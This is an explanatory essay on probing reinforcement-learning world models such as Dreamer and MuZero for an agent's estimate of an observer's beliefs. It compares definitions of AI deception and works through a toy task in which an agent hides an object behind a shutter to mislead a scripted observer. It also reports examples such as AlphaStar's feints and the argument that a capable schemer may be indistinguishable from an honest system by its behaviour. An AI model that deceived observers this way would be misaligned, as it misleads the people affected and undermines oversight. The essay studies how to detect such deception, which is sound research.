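# Probing world models for an agent's beliefs about other agents' beliefs

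## World models, nested beliefs and probes

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that learns to predict how the agent's situation will change as it acts. The agents discussed here learn by reinforcement, which means that they act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to get more of it. Two families of these agents, Dreamer and MuZero, rely heavily on a world model. Dreamer trains on its model's predictions, and MuZero searches through them before each move. In both, the model compresses what the agent has seen so far into a vector of numbers, called the latent state, and uses it to predict what will happen next.

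A world model often has to predict the behaviour of people and other agents, which depends on what they believe. Its latent state might therefore contain the agent's estimate of what an observer believes or will come to believe. Safety researchers have a reason to look for this estimate, since many definitions of deception refer to what the deceiver expects the other party to believe. Investigators can ask a person or a chatbot about this expectation, though the answer may be unreliable, but they have to read the internals of an agent that outputs only joystick movements. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this from start to finish on a Dreamer- or MuZero-style agent, so any assessment has to reason from related results.

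### Belief states

Most agents see only part of their surroundings, as a card player sees only one hand. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses a POMDP in which the world has a true state $S_t$ at time $t$ and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The agent's history $H_t$ consists of all its observations so far and all its past actions. Its belief state is the distribution $p(S_t \mid H_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world given that history. An agent with the correct belief state can work out the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) without keeping the history.

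Keeping a belief up to date takes two operations. The agent first pushes its old belief through the dynamics, asking where each possible state could have gone after the latest action. It then reweights the results by how well each one explains the new observation:

$$b_t(s') = \beta \; O(o_t \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, $O$ gives the probability of the observation, and $\beta$ rescales the numbers to sum to one.

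The tiger game is a toy problem that shows how updating a belief can change the best action. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a version in which a contestant faces two doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. Listening has a payoff of −1 and indicates the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. The contestant starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and opening the right door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, which is worse than listening. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the door's average value to about 6.7. On immediate payoffs alone, opening the door is better than listening once the probability exceeds 0.9, so the second growl changes the sensible action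 even though the tiger has not moved.

### The two-box example

An observer watches an object go into the left-hand box of two. A shutter then blocks the observer's view while the agent moves the object to the right-hand box. Next, the observer opens the box it thinks is more likely to hold the object, and the agent receives a reward if that box is empty. Psychologists give young children false-belief tests with much the same layout.

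The observer in this version is a short script that assumes objects change boxes in one such round in ten. It saw the object go into the left box, so it starts with probability 1.0 on "left". The closed shutter gives it no new observation with which to reweight, so only the dynamics step of the update applies, which lowers the probability of "left" to 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. The observer then opens the left box and finds it empty. The agent moved the object itself, so it correctly puts all its probability on "right".

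A scripted observer is convenient because the experimenter can compute its belief exactly at every step, which nobody can do for a human observer.

### Beliefs about beliefs

From the agent's side, the observer's belief is one more hidden fact about the world. The agent can have a belief about it in just the sense that it has a belief about the boxes. Moreno and colleagues write the recursion in two lines, for an agent $i$ and another agent $j$:

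$$B^0_t(i) = p(S_t \mid H_t(i)), \qquad B^1_t(i) = p\big(B^0_t(j) \mid H_t(i)\big)$$

The left-hand expression is the agent's own belief. The right-hand one is its nested belief, a distribution over the beliefs that the other agent might hold, given only the agent's own history. Moreno and colleagues call these zeroth-order and first-order beliefs, and continue to higher orders, starting with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Papers number the orders differently, so "own" and "nested" are safer terms.

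Defining a nested belief as a distribution over distributions keeps information that a single number for what the other party probably thinks, though simpler, would lose. A variant of the tiger game in the same paper shows this. One player listens at the doors, and on each round there is a 50% chance of a growl that reveals the tiger's door. A second player stands further off and can hear whether the tiger growled but not where. After a first growl, the second player should split its probability evenly between "the first player is sure of left" and "the first player is sure of right". After silence, it should be certain that the first player is still at 50–50. The average belief is 0.5 for each door in both cases, but the first player will open a door after the growl and go on listening after silence. The second player's task is to guess which of these the first player will do, and the average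 doesn't distinguish between them.

The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose the agent has learned the observer's script but thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the observer peeked round the shutter. Its nested belief then assigns probability 0.8 to the observer giving the left box 0.9, and probability 0.2 to the observer giving it 0. The average is 0.72, which is not what the observer believes in either case.

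Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi supplied the general theory, which they called interactive POMDPs. An ordinary POMDP treats whatever other agents do as noise in the dynamics, without modeling their minds. In an interactive POMDP, each possible state pairs a condition of the physical world with a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs, preferences and way of choosing. To update its own beliefs, the agent has to work out what the other agent would have done and observed, and then how the other agent would have revised its belief in response.

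Two features of the theory apply to the two-box example. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can write directly into another's mind. Actions change other agents' beliefs only by changing something those agents can observe, which is why the shutter matters so much in the example. The nesting must also be finite, because infinitely nested beliefs are computable only in the limit. Their finite version builds up from level-0 agents, who have beliefs only about the physical world. If an agent considers $M$ models at every level, solving a problem with $l$ levels amounts to solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, each of which is already hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to track beliefs by sampling them at each level. Sampling beliefs doesn't reduce the number of possible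 policies, a second source of computation that the same paper cuts substantially but does not eliminate. The two-box example needs only one level of nesting, since the observer's script contains beliefs about boxes but none about the agent's mind.

### Four quantities

Discussions of "what the observer believes" can easily confuse three beliefs. The agent's own belief is about the object. The observer's actual belief is a fact about the observer, whether or not the agent knows about it. The nested belief is the agent's estimate of the observer's belief, so it can be wrong. For example, if the shutter has a hole that the agent has not noticed, the observer may be certain of "right" while the agent still estimates that the observer assigns probability 0.9 to "left".

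The forecast belief looks ahead: it is the nested belief that the agent expects to hold true later if it takes a given action. An agent choosing what to do needs this one, because its reward depends on what the observer thinks at the moment of opening a box. For an agent that has learned the script, the values are:

| | As the shutter closes | After the agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | left | right |
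| Agent's own belief | left 1.0 | right 1.0 |
| Observer's actual belief | left 1.0 | left 0.9 |
| Agent's nested belief | observer gives left 1.0 | observer gives left 0.9 |
| Agent's forecast belief, for the moment the observer chooses | left 0.9, whether or not the agent moves the object | left 0.9 |

The bottom row shows that moving the object behind a closed shutter leads to the same forecast as leaving it alone, because the observer can't see whether the agent moves it. The move does change whether the observer's belief will be true. If the agent had moved the object in full view before the shutter closed, the forecast for "left" would have dropped to 0.1, and the observer would have opened the right-hand box and found the object.

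An interactive POMDP has a labelled variable for a nested belief. Dreamer and MuZero don't, so if they represent nested beliefs, they do so somewhere in a learned vector, in a form their designers didn't specify.

### Dreamer

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) defines a world model as a learned distribution over the next latent state, the next observation and the reward, given the current latent state and an action. The latent state can be the true state if the agent sees everything. Otherwise, the model has to infer the latent state from the history, and the paper calls this inferred state "belief-like".

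The Dreamer design that most researchers still work with is the third. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, and it became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model:

$$
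\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{outputs:}\quad & \hat x_t,\ \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The latent state consists of two vectors, $h_t$ and $z_t$. A recurrent network computes the deterministic vector $h_t$, which carries the memory, from the previous latent state and action. The model samples the stochastic vector $z_t$ from a distribution that the network outputs. *ARROW* (2026), a recent variant, represents $z_t$ with 32 discrete variables that have 32 possible values each.

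When the agent has an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, the model draws $z_t$ from the posterior, which takes that observation into account. When the agent is imagining, without an observation, the model draws $z_t$ from the prior, which depends only on the memory. An agent with its gripper over the left box can therefore run its model forward under "move the object" and get a sequence of imagined states without touching anything. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such a sequence a rollout and reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment.

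From the latent state, a decoder reconstructs the observation and two further outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The training objective has three parts, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\ \|\ p\,]\big)\\
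L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss penalises poor reconstructions and poor predictions of reward and continuation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the distribution that training holds fixed in each term. The dynamics loss pulls the prior towards the posterior, so the model learns to predict its encoding of an observation without seeing that observation. The representation loss pulls the posterior towards the prior, ten times more weakly, which makes the encodings easier to predict. Once a divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, clipping switches that term off so that training focuses on the prediction loss.

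Dreamer's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward, train on imagined states in short rollouts of 16 steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions from the current latent state without lookahead, so Dreamer "plans" mainly by training on imagined rollouts beforehand. In the set-up of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the actor and critic losses on imagined states do not directly change the world model's weights. The latent state's contents therefore depend directly on the world model's own losses and only indirectly on the actor, through the experience it gathers.

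A Dreamer state contains a single draw of $z_t$ and doesn't list separate probabilities for the left and right boxes, so it is not itself a belief. If the state does encode such probabilities, researchers have to decode them.

### MuZero

MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules and matched AlphaZero, a program that had them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions. (The letter $h$ now names a function and has nothing to do with Dreamer's memory vector.)

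$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations into an initial latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes any latent state and returns a policy and a value, which is the expected total future reward from that state.

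MuZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search over these functions. Starting from $s^0$, the search tries sequences of actions in latent space, more often following branches that look good or that it has rarely tried. At the end of a branch it uses the learned value, whereas older versions of tree search would continue with random moves (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). MuZero then picks a real action according to how often the search visited each option. Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed 800 simulated sequences per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

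Training takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions that the agent actually took into $g$ for five steps, and compares the outputs with the record:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward loss compares each predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. The value loss compares the predicted value with $G$, which is the final result in a board game and, in Atari, several steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The policy loss compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the distribution of visits that the search produced, so MuZero's predicted policy gradually becomes more like the search's output. The last term keeps the weights small.

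Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero has no decoder. Its latent state does not have to match the real state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct an observation. It only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, a property called value equivalence.

The original MuZero also has deterministic dynamics and, according to a footnote in its paper, does not directly address games of imperfect information such as poker. Even so, nothing in the published design should prevent MuZero from learning the two-box example. The agent can see the object and the shutter, and a script determines the observer's choice, so the agent faces an ordinary single-player problem with a predictable end.

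### Their successors

Dreamer 4 was the latest version of Dreamer named on Hafner's website as of late November 2026. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it replaces the recurrent state-space model with two networks. The first, the tokenizer, compresses video frames into continuous representations. The second, a transformer (the architecture behind large language models), predicts the next frame's representation by starting from noise and removing it in four passes. Reinforcement learning still happens in imagination, with the transformer frozen by default. Dreamer 4 learned only from recorded play to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its latent state is harder to read than that of earlier versions because it no longer has a single compact pair $(h_t, z_t)$. An investigator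 has to choose among the tokenizer's outputs and the activations of many transformer layers.

The older design is still in use. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on DreamerV3 and two descendants, TWISTER and R2I, which replace its recurrent network with a transformer and a structured state-space model, respectively. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares DreamerV3 with R2-Dreamer, among others. DreamerV3 reconstructs the observation, whereas R2-Dreamer aligns the latent state with the encoder's summary of that observation.

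Work building on MuZero has gone in more varied directions. EfficientZero V2 extended the approach to continuous actions, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on it. *UniZero* used a transformer as the world model. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extended UniZero into ScaleZero, a single network that performs about as well as specialised agents across Atari games, simulated control tasks and text adventures. ScaleZero's loss keeps MuZero's reward, value and policy terms and adds a fourth, which trains the model to predict its own next latent state. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) splits the latent state, which is a single vector in standard MuZero-style agents, into slots meant to correspond to objects.

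### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity, called the label, from the internal state of a network whose weights stay frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. Its probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The label need not be anything the network learned to output, so a researcher can test whether information about almost any factor is present at a given point in the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that a successful probe shows that the information correlates with the internal state, but not whether the network uses it.

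In the two-box example, the researcher would run a trained agent through many rounds and save its latent state at each step, labeled with the probability that the observer's script gives to "left" at that moment. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the label from the latent state on some rounds and test it on others. The rounds have to vary, with the shutter staying open in some and the object starting on the right in others, because a probe could match a constant label of 0.9 without using the latent state. Even then, the label is the observer's actual belief. The researcher wants the nested belief, the agent's estimate of the observer's belief, which has no record outside the agent. The label can stand in for it only to the extent that the agent's estimate is accurate.

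## What definitions of deception require the agent to expect

An investigator needs to know what the agent believes about another agent's beliefs only if the definition of deception requires it, and several definitions don't. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that an earlier review led by Starace covered 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, and that 39% of them gave no formal definition of deception. Researchers who do define it disagree about how much an investigator must know about the deceiver. Philosophers usually require an intention and a belief. Some computer scientists infer both from what the agent would do if circumstances changed, and others consider mainly the effect on the receiver of the signal.

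### Intending a false belief

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief, and knows or believes that it is false. The dictionary definition requires only causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the reasons for thinking the dictionary definition too broad. That definition would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. It would also count Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves Paul expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases.

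Deceiving in this sense requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not deception. Deceiving doesn't require language, since someone can deceive by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried. Lack of language therefore doesn't rule out deception by an agent that can only move a joystick.

Philosophers have proposed several changes to the traditional definition. One weakens the last requirement, so that the deceiver only has to lack the belief rather than think it false. Under this version, Michael deceives Gertrude if he has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces her that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Another change adds cases in which the deceiver causes the victim to keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. A third requires the deceiver to supply evidence. Under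 this requirement, Andrew does not deceive Ben by operating on his brain to make him believe in English vampires, but he does if he writes a book purporting to prove that they exist and Ben believes it.

All the definitions that require intention also constrain what the agent expects, because it is hard to see how an agent could intend an observer to believe "left" without expecting its action to have some chance of causing that belief. The agent must therefore have a forecast belief in which the observer favours "left", alongside an own belief that does not. The forecast must also help explain the agent's choice, since an agent that foresees the observer's mistake but would have acted the same way without it has not intended the mistake.

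### Belief and intention read from behaviour

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions of deception that can be applied without access to the agent's internals. Ward and other colleagues had developed them for structural causal games, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing which affect which others.

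Their main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller observes which. The signaller then defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

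If the target attacks only after a retreat, a weak signaller earns 2 by defending, because it avoids the attack but takes the action it likes less, and 1 by retreating, because the target then attacks. A strong signaller earns 3 by defending and 0 by retreating. Both types therefore defend, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence, and the signaller is still strong with probability 0.9. The target earns 0.9 on average by leaving the signaller alone and 0.1 by attacking. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

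Sahbane and colleagues say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Under this definition, the target believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false.

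Their test for intention is also counterfactual. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to prefer its policy to some alternative. To find out, one supposes that the outcome will happen anyway and checks whether the agent would then be willing to switch. The alternative here is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The payoffs give the signaller these average earnings:

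| Signaller's policy | Target attacks only after a retreat | Target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

In the real game, always defending is better for the signaller than honesty by 0.1. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be better by 0.1, so the signaller would switch to it. This shows that the signaller defended when weak in order to prevent the attack, which meets the test for intention.

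A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ has a false belief about a proposition $\phi$, and $S$ does not believe $\phi$. In the war game, $\phi$ is "the signaller is strong". The last step of the paper's worked example has the signaller not believing that it is weak, but this is a misprint, since the definition needs "strong".

A signaller that follows the equilibrium policy would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. Its behaviour doesn't depend on its type, so by the behavioural definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, and the corrected condition holds. This is an odd reason for the condition to hold, because a weak signaller has just observed that it is weak and, in the ordinary sense, knows it. That knowledge cannot be detected from its behaviour under this policy, but a probe might detect it.

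### An agent without beliefs about beliefs

The first condition for deception in the war game is about the target's decision. The target's belief appears only in the second condition, as a fact about the target. A signaller can therefore meet all three conditions without representing anyone's beliefs. For example, it could store two numbers for the weak type, 2 for defending and 1 for retreating, and choose the action with the larger number.

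Intentionally causing someone's decision is not enough for deception, since teachers do it too. Sahbane and colleagues built a second game to show what happens when a training method ignores the difference between influence and deception. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report, and the target bets on the number. Usually the signaller profits from a correct bet, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the target. One training method removed the signaller's influence on the target's decision. This produced honest play in the war game, but in the second game the signaller could not earn anything and had nothing to learn. Another method rejected only the policies that met the whole definition of deception, and it found the best honest policy in both games.

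The second method checks every possible setting of each game, which is feasible because the games last one step and have few settings. Sahbane and colleagues warn that larger problems may need sampling instead. They hold the target's policy fixed.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory of intention further, and under its account the same approach could show that the signaller intended the false belief itself. The paper distinguishes side effects from means. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. Necessary steps towards a goal do count as intended. A robot that fetches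 coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive.

By the same reasoning, if the signaller's action affects the target's decision only through the target's belief, the signaller also intends the belief. But this depends on which graph contains the belief. Ward and colleagues allow for a graph of the agent's own view of the world and a graph of the world as it is. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who is in fact his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian achieved what Louis wanted, but in Louis's own model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people, so he did not intend the collision.

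The behavioural and subjective notions of intention similarly give different results for the signaller with two stored numbers. A researcher can draw a graph of the real game that includes the target's belief, and conclude from behaviour that the signaller intends to make that belief false. But the signaller's own model has no variable for the target's belief. Ward and colleagues show that the two notions coincide if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. A robustly optimal agent is roughly one that would keep choosing the best policy if its environment changed. A trained network may well fail to do that in situations unlike its training, and the two notions can then differ.

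### The intention test applied to the boxes

Sahbane and colleagues' test gives a less obvious result in the two-box example. If the agent's reward is set at 1, its possible policies compare as follows:

| Agent's policy | Reward with the script | Reward if the observer opens the left box regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the object on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move it in full view | 0 | 1 |
| Move it behind the shutter | 1 | 1 |

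If the alternative is to leave the object alone, guaranteeing that the observer opens the left box does not improve that alternative, since the object would still be in the box. By this comparison, the agent intends the left box to be empty but does not intend the observer's choice. It takes advantage of a choice the observer was going to make anyway.

The alternative could instead be to move the object in full view. If the observer were sure to open the left box, an open move would work just as well as a hidden one, so the agent's reason for waiting for the shutter is to influence the observer's choice. This means the agent intends the observer to open the left box. The observer believes the object is on the left, which is false because the agent has just moved it to the right. Whether the hidden move counts as deception therefore depends on the alternative. Sahbane and colleagues' checking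 procedure makes this explicit by taking a reference policy as an input.

The forecast beliefs from the two-box example fit this pattern. The forecast is the same for the hidden move as for leaving the object alone, and only the open move changes it. The forecast therefore cannot explain why the agent chose the hidden move over leaving the object alone. To show that the forecast led the agent to choose the hidden move, an investigator should compare that move with the open move.

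Philosophers who think a deceiver must provide evidence for the false belief would still doubt that the hidden move is deception, because the agent gives the observer no evidence. The example would satisfy them if the agent first put the object in the left box while the observer watched, already planning to move it in secret. The agent would then have provided the evidence for the belief it later makes false.

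### Effects on the receiver

Functional definitions leave out intention. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, take theirs from the study of animal signalling. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that does not match the signaller's own and acts on it. The action must be a reasonable response to that belief and bring the signaller an actual or potential gain.

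The last condition depends more on the agent's beliefs than the survey's summary suggests. The summary refers to false beliefs, which an investigator can check against the world. The formal version compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, and the receiver's belief need not be false. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, shows the difference. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner about where a comrade is hiding. He tells them the cemetery, believing this to be untrue, but the comrade is there. The guards arrest the comrade and release the prisoner. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about the hiding place, because what they came to believe was true. Under the formal conditions of Chen and colleagues, he did deceive them, because they acted reasonably on a belief he did not share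 and he gained by it. Applying that definition therefore requires some knowledge of what the signaller believes, but not of what it expects the receiver to believe.

Chen and colleagues also have to separate deception from lucky error. If a chatbot invents a citation that happens to impress a user, that alone does not count as deception. They propose looking for signs of strategy that an outsider can measure without a theory of the agent's mind. The signal should become more likely the more it benefits the signaller, and it should recur reliably in similar situations. Controlled interventions should also show that the signal changes what the receiver believes and does.

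Some measures drop the signaller's belief as well. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, score a conversation by how far it moves the listener from the truth:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^{n}\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0}\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ no longer stands for a single proposition but lists the true facts as ones and zeros. The listener's beliefs about those facts are $b^0$ before the speaker's $n$ utterances and $b^n$ after them, and the bars add up the differences. In one task, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and the score rises as the buyer's beliefs about the house become less accurate. Twenty people rated 60 of these dialogues for deceptiveness. The score correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.584 to 0.738 for four other measures.

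The formula has no term for what the speaker believed, expected or intended. This matters less in these experiments because the seller's instructions contain the true features of the house, so the truth can stand in for the seller's belief. In other settings, an honest seller with the wrong floor plan would score as badly as a liar. The formula also assumes that the facts don't change. If the object's final position counts as the truth, the observer's belief in "left" goes from 1.0 to 0.9 when it should be 0, so the hidden move scores −0.1, as if it had slightly informed the observer. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti et al., 2025), which designs policies to mislead an observer about an agent's reward, also defines deception by what the observer infers.

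### Whether the agent's internals matter

People who care mainly about harm have good reason to define deception by behaviour alone. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and states that this does not require an AI system to have literal beliefs or goals. One of its examples is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which learned to send troops as a distraction to a place it did not plan to attack. An opponent who falls for the feint is worse off whether or not the network represents what the opponent is thinking.

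Park and colleagues also argue from functionalism, the dominant view of the mind in philosophy and cognitive science, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever its internal make-up. If attributing beliefs and goals to a system is the best way to explain its behaviour, that is evidence that it has them. On this view, requiring a decodable forecast before calling an agent deceptive sets a condition that nobody imposes on people. Representationalists disagree, because they think a belief requires an internal state that can be true or false and has causal powers. An investigator with a probe would be looking for something close to that.

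A definition of deception based only on behaviour ignores that different mechanisms can produce the same misleading result. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. A behavioural definition would count this as deception, although nothing in the system chose the false report for its effect.

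Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same point about trained behaviour. They call it passive deception when a stick insect's body misleads predators, and conditioned deception when a dog whines at the door because whining has led to play in the garden, regardless of whether its owner thinks it needs to urinate. Complex deception, the kind that matters most to safety researchers, means acting because of the effect on another's mental state. Like the dog, an agent that waits for shutters may have learned only that moving objects is rewarded when the shutter is down, without estimating what the observer believes.

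Behavioural experiments can do a lot to separate these explanations. Smith and colleagues suggest watching whether the dog carries on when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, conditioning becomes the more likely explanation. Shkolnikov compares falsely denying a trade, which protects the profit, with falsely confessing to one, which gains nothing. A preference for falsehood only when it brings a gain is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the choice. For the boxes, an experimenter could let the agent see the observer peek round the shutter, then check whether the agent changes its plan.

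Even a positive result would be inconclusive, because the agent may have learned in training that it gets no reward when an observer peeks, and may respond to that cue without representing the observer's belief. Testing with new cues would give stronger evidence, but experiments can't cover every cue. Smith and colleagues also report a common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest system by its behaviour. This is the best reason to read the agent's forecast directly. If the agent has one, and it changes with the observer's view in situations that no experimenter rewarded, it becomes much less plausible that the agent is only responding to cues.

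Failing to find a forecast would be much less informative than finding one. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs as whatever best predicts behaviour, so they do not require an explicit internal representation. Their analogy is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may find each attack by search, without any internal feature that represents "discovered attack". They do not find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but MuZero does choose its moves by tree search. It could wait for the shutter because that branch of the search ends in a reward, with nothing in its latent state that represents the observer's belief. A probe would then find no forecast, but the agent could still be deceptive under Sahbane and colleagues' definition.

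## When training gives a world model reason to represent an observer's belief

A probe can find an estimate of the observer's belief only if training has put one in the latent state. Neither Dreamer nor MuZero has a loss for estimating other agents' beliefs, so an estimate will appear only if it helps predict what their losses do score: observations and rewards for Dreamer, and rewards, values and policies for MuZero. One can derive from these losses which differences between observers a perfectly trained latent state must preserve. Real training is imperfect, so the derivation shows only what training encourages a network to store, and finding out what a particular network has stored requires an experiment.

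### What Dreamer must keep

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sort latent states by what they can predict. Write $\phi(H)$ for the latent state that a network computes from a history $H$. In their most demanding class, the latent state predicts the expected reward and the next observation $o'$ as well as the whole history would:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid H, a] = R(\phi(H), a), \qquad P(o' \mid H, a) = P(o' \mid \phi(H), a)$$

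Ni and colleagues put a 2019 forerunner of Dreamer in this class. Dreamer's own losses lead there in two steps. The dynamics loss trains the latent state to predict its successor $z'$, and the prediction loss trains a decoder to recover the observation from whatever latent state the model is in. Together they give

$$P(o' \mid H, a) = \sum_{z'} P(o' \mid z')\, P(z' \mid \phi(H), a)$$

and the same reasoning extends to the observation after that, and so on. Two histories can therefore share a latent state only if they lead to the same chances of every later observation and reward, whatever the agent does.

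An observer's belief matters here only insofar as it affects what the agent will see the observer do. In the two-box example, the agent will see which box the observer opens, so its latent state has to distinguish an observer who will open the left box from one who will open the right, but it need not distinguish degrees of confidence. Suppose that in some rounds the observer watches through frosted glass and assigns "left" a probability of only 0.625 before the shutter closes. The script then lowers this to 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. The observer still opens the left box, as it would at 0.9, and nothing in the agent's later observations reveals the difference.

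Dreamer needs the probability that a box will open, which may not match anyone's belief about the object. If the agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the observer peeked round the shutter, it should expect the left box to open with probability 0.8. The observer's credence in "left" is 0 if it peeked and 0.9 if it didn't. A probe trained on the observer's credence could therefore fail on this agent even though the agent predicts the observer as well as possible.

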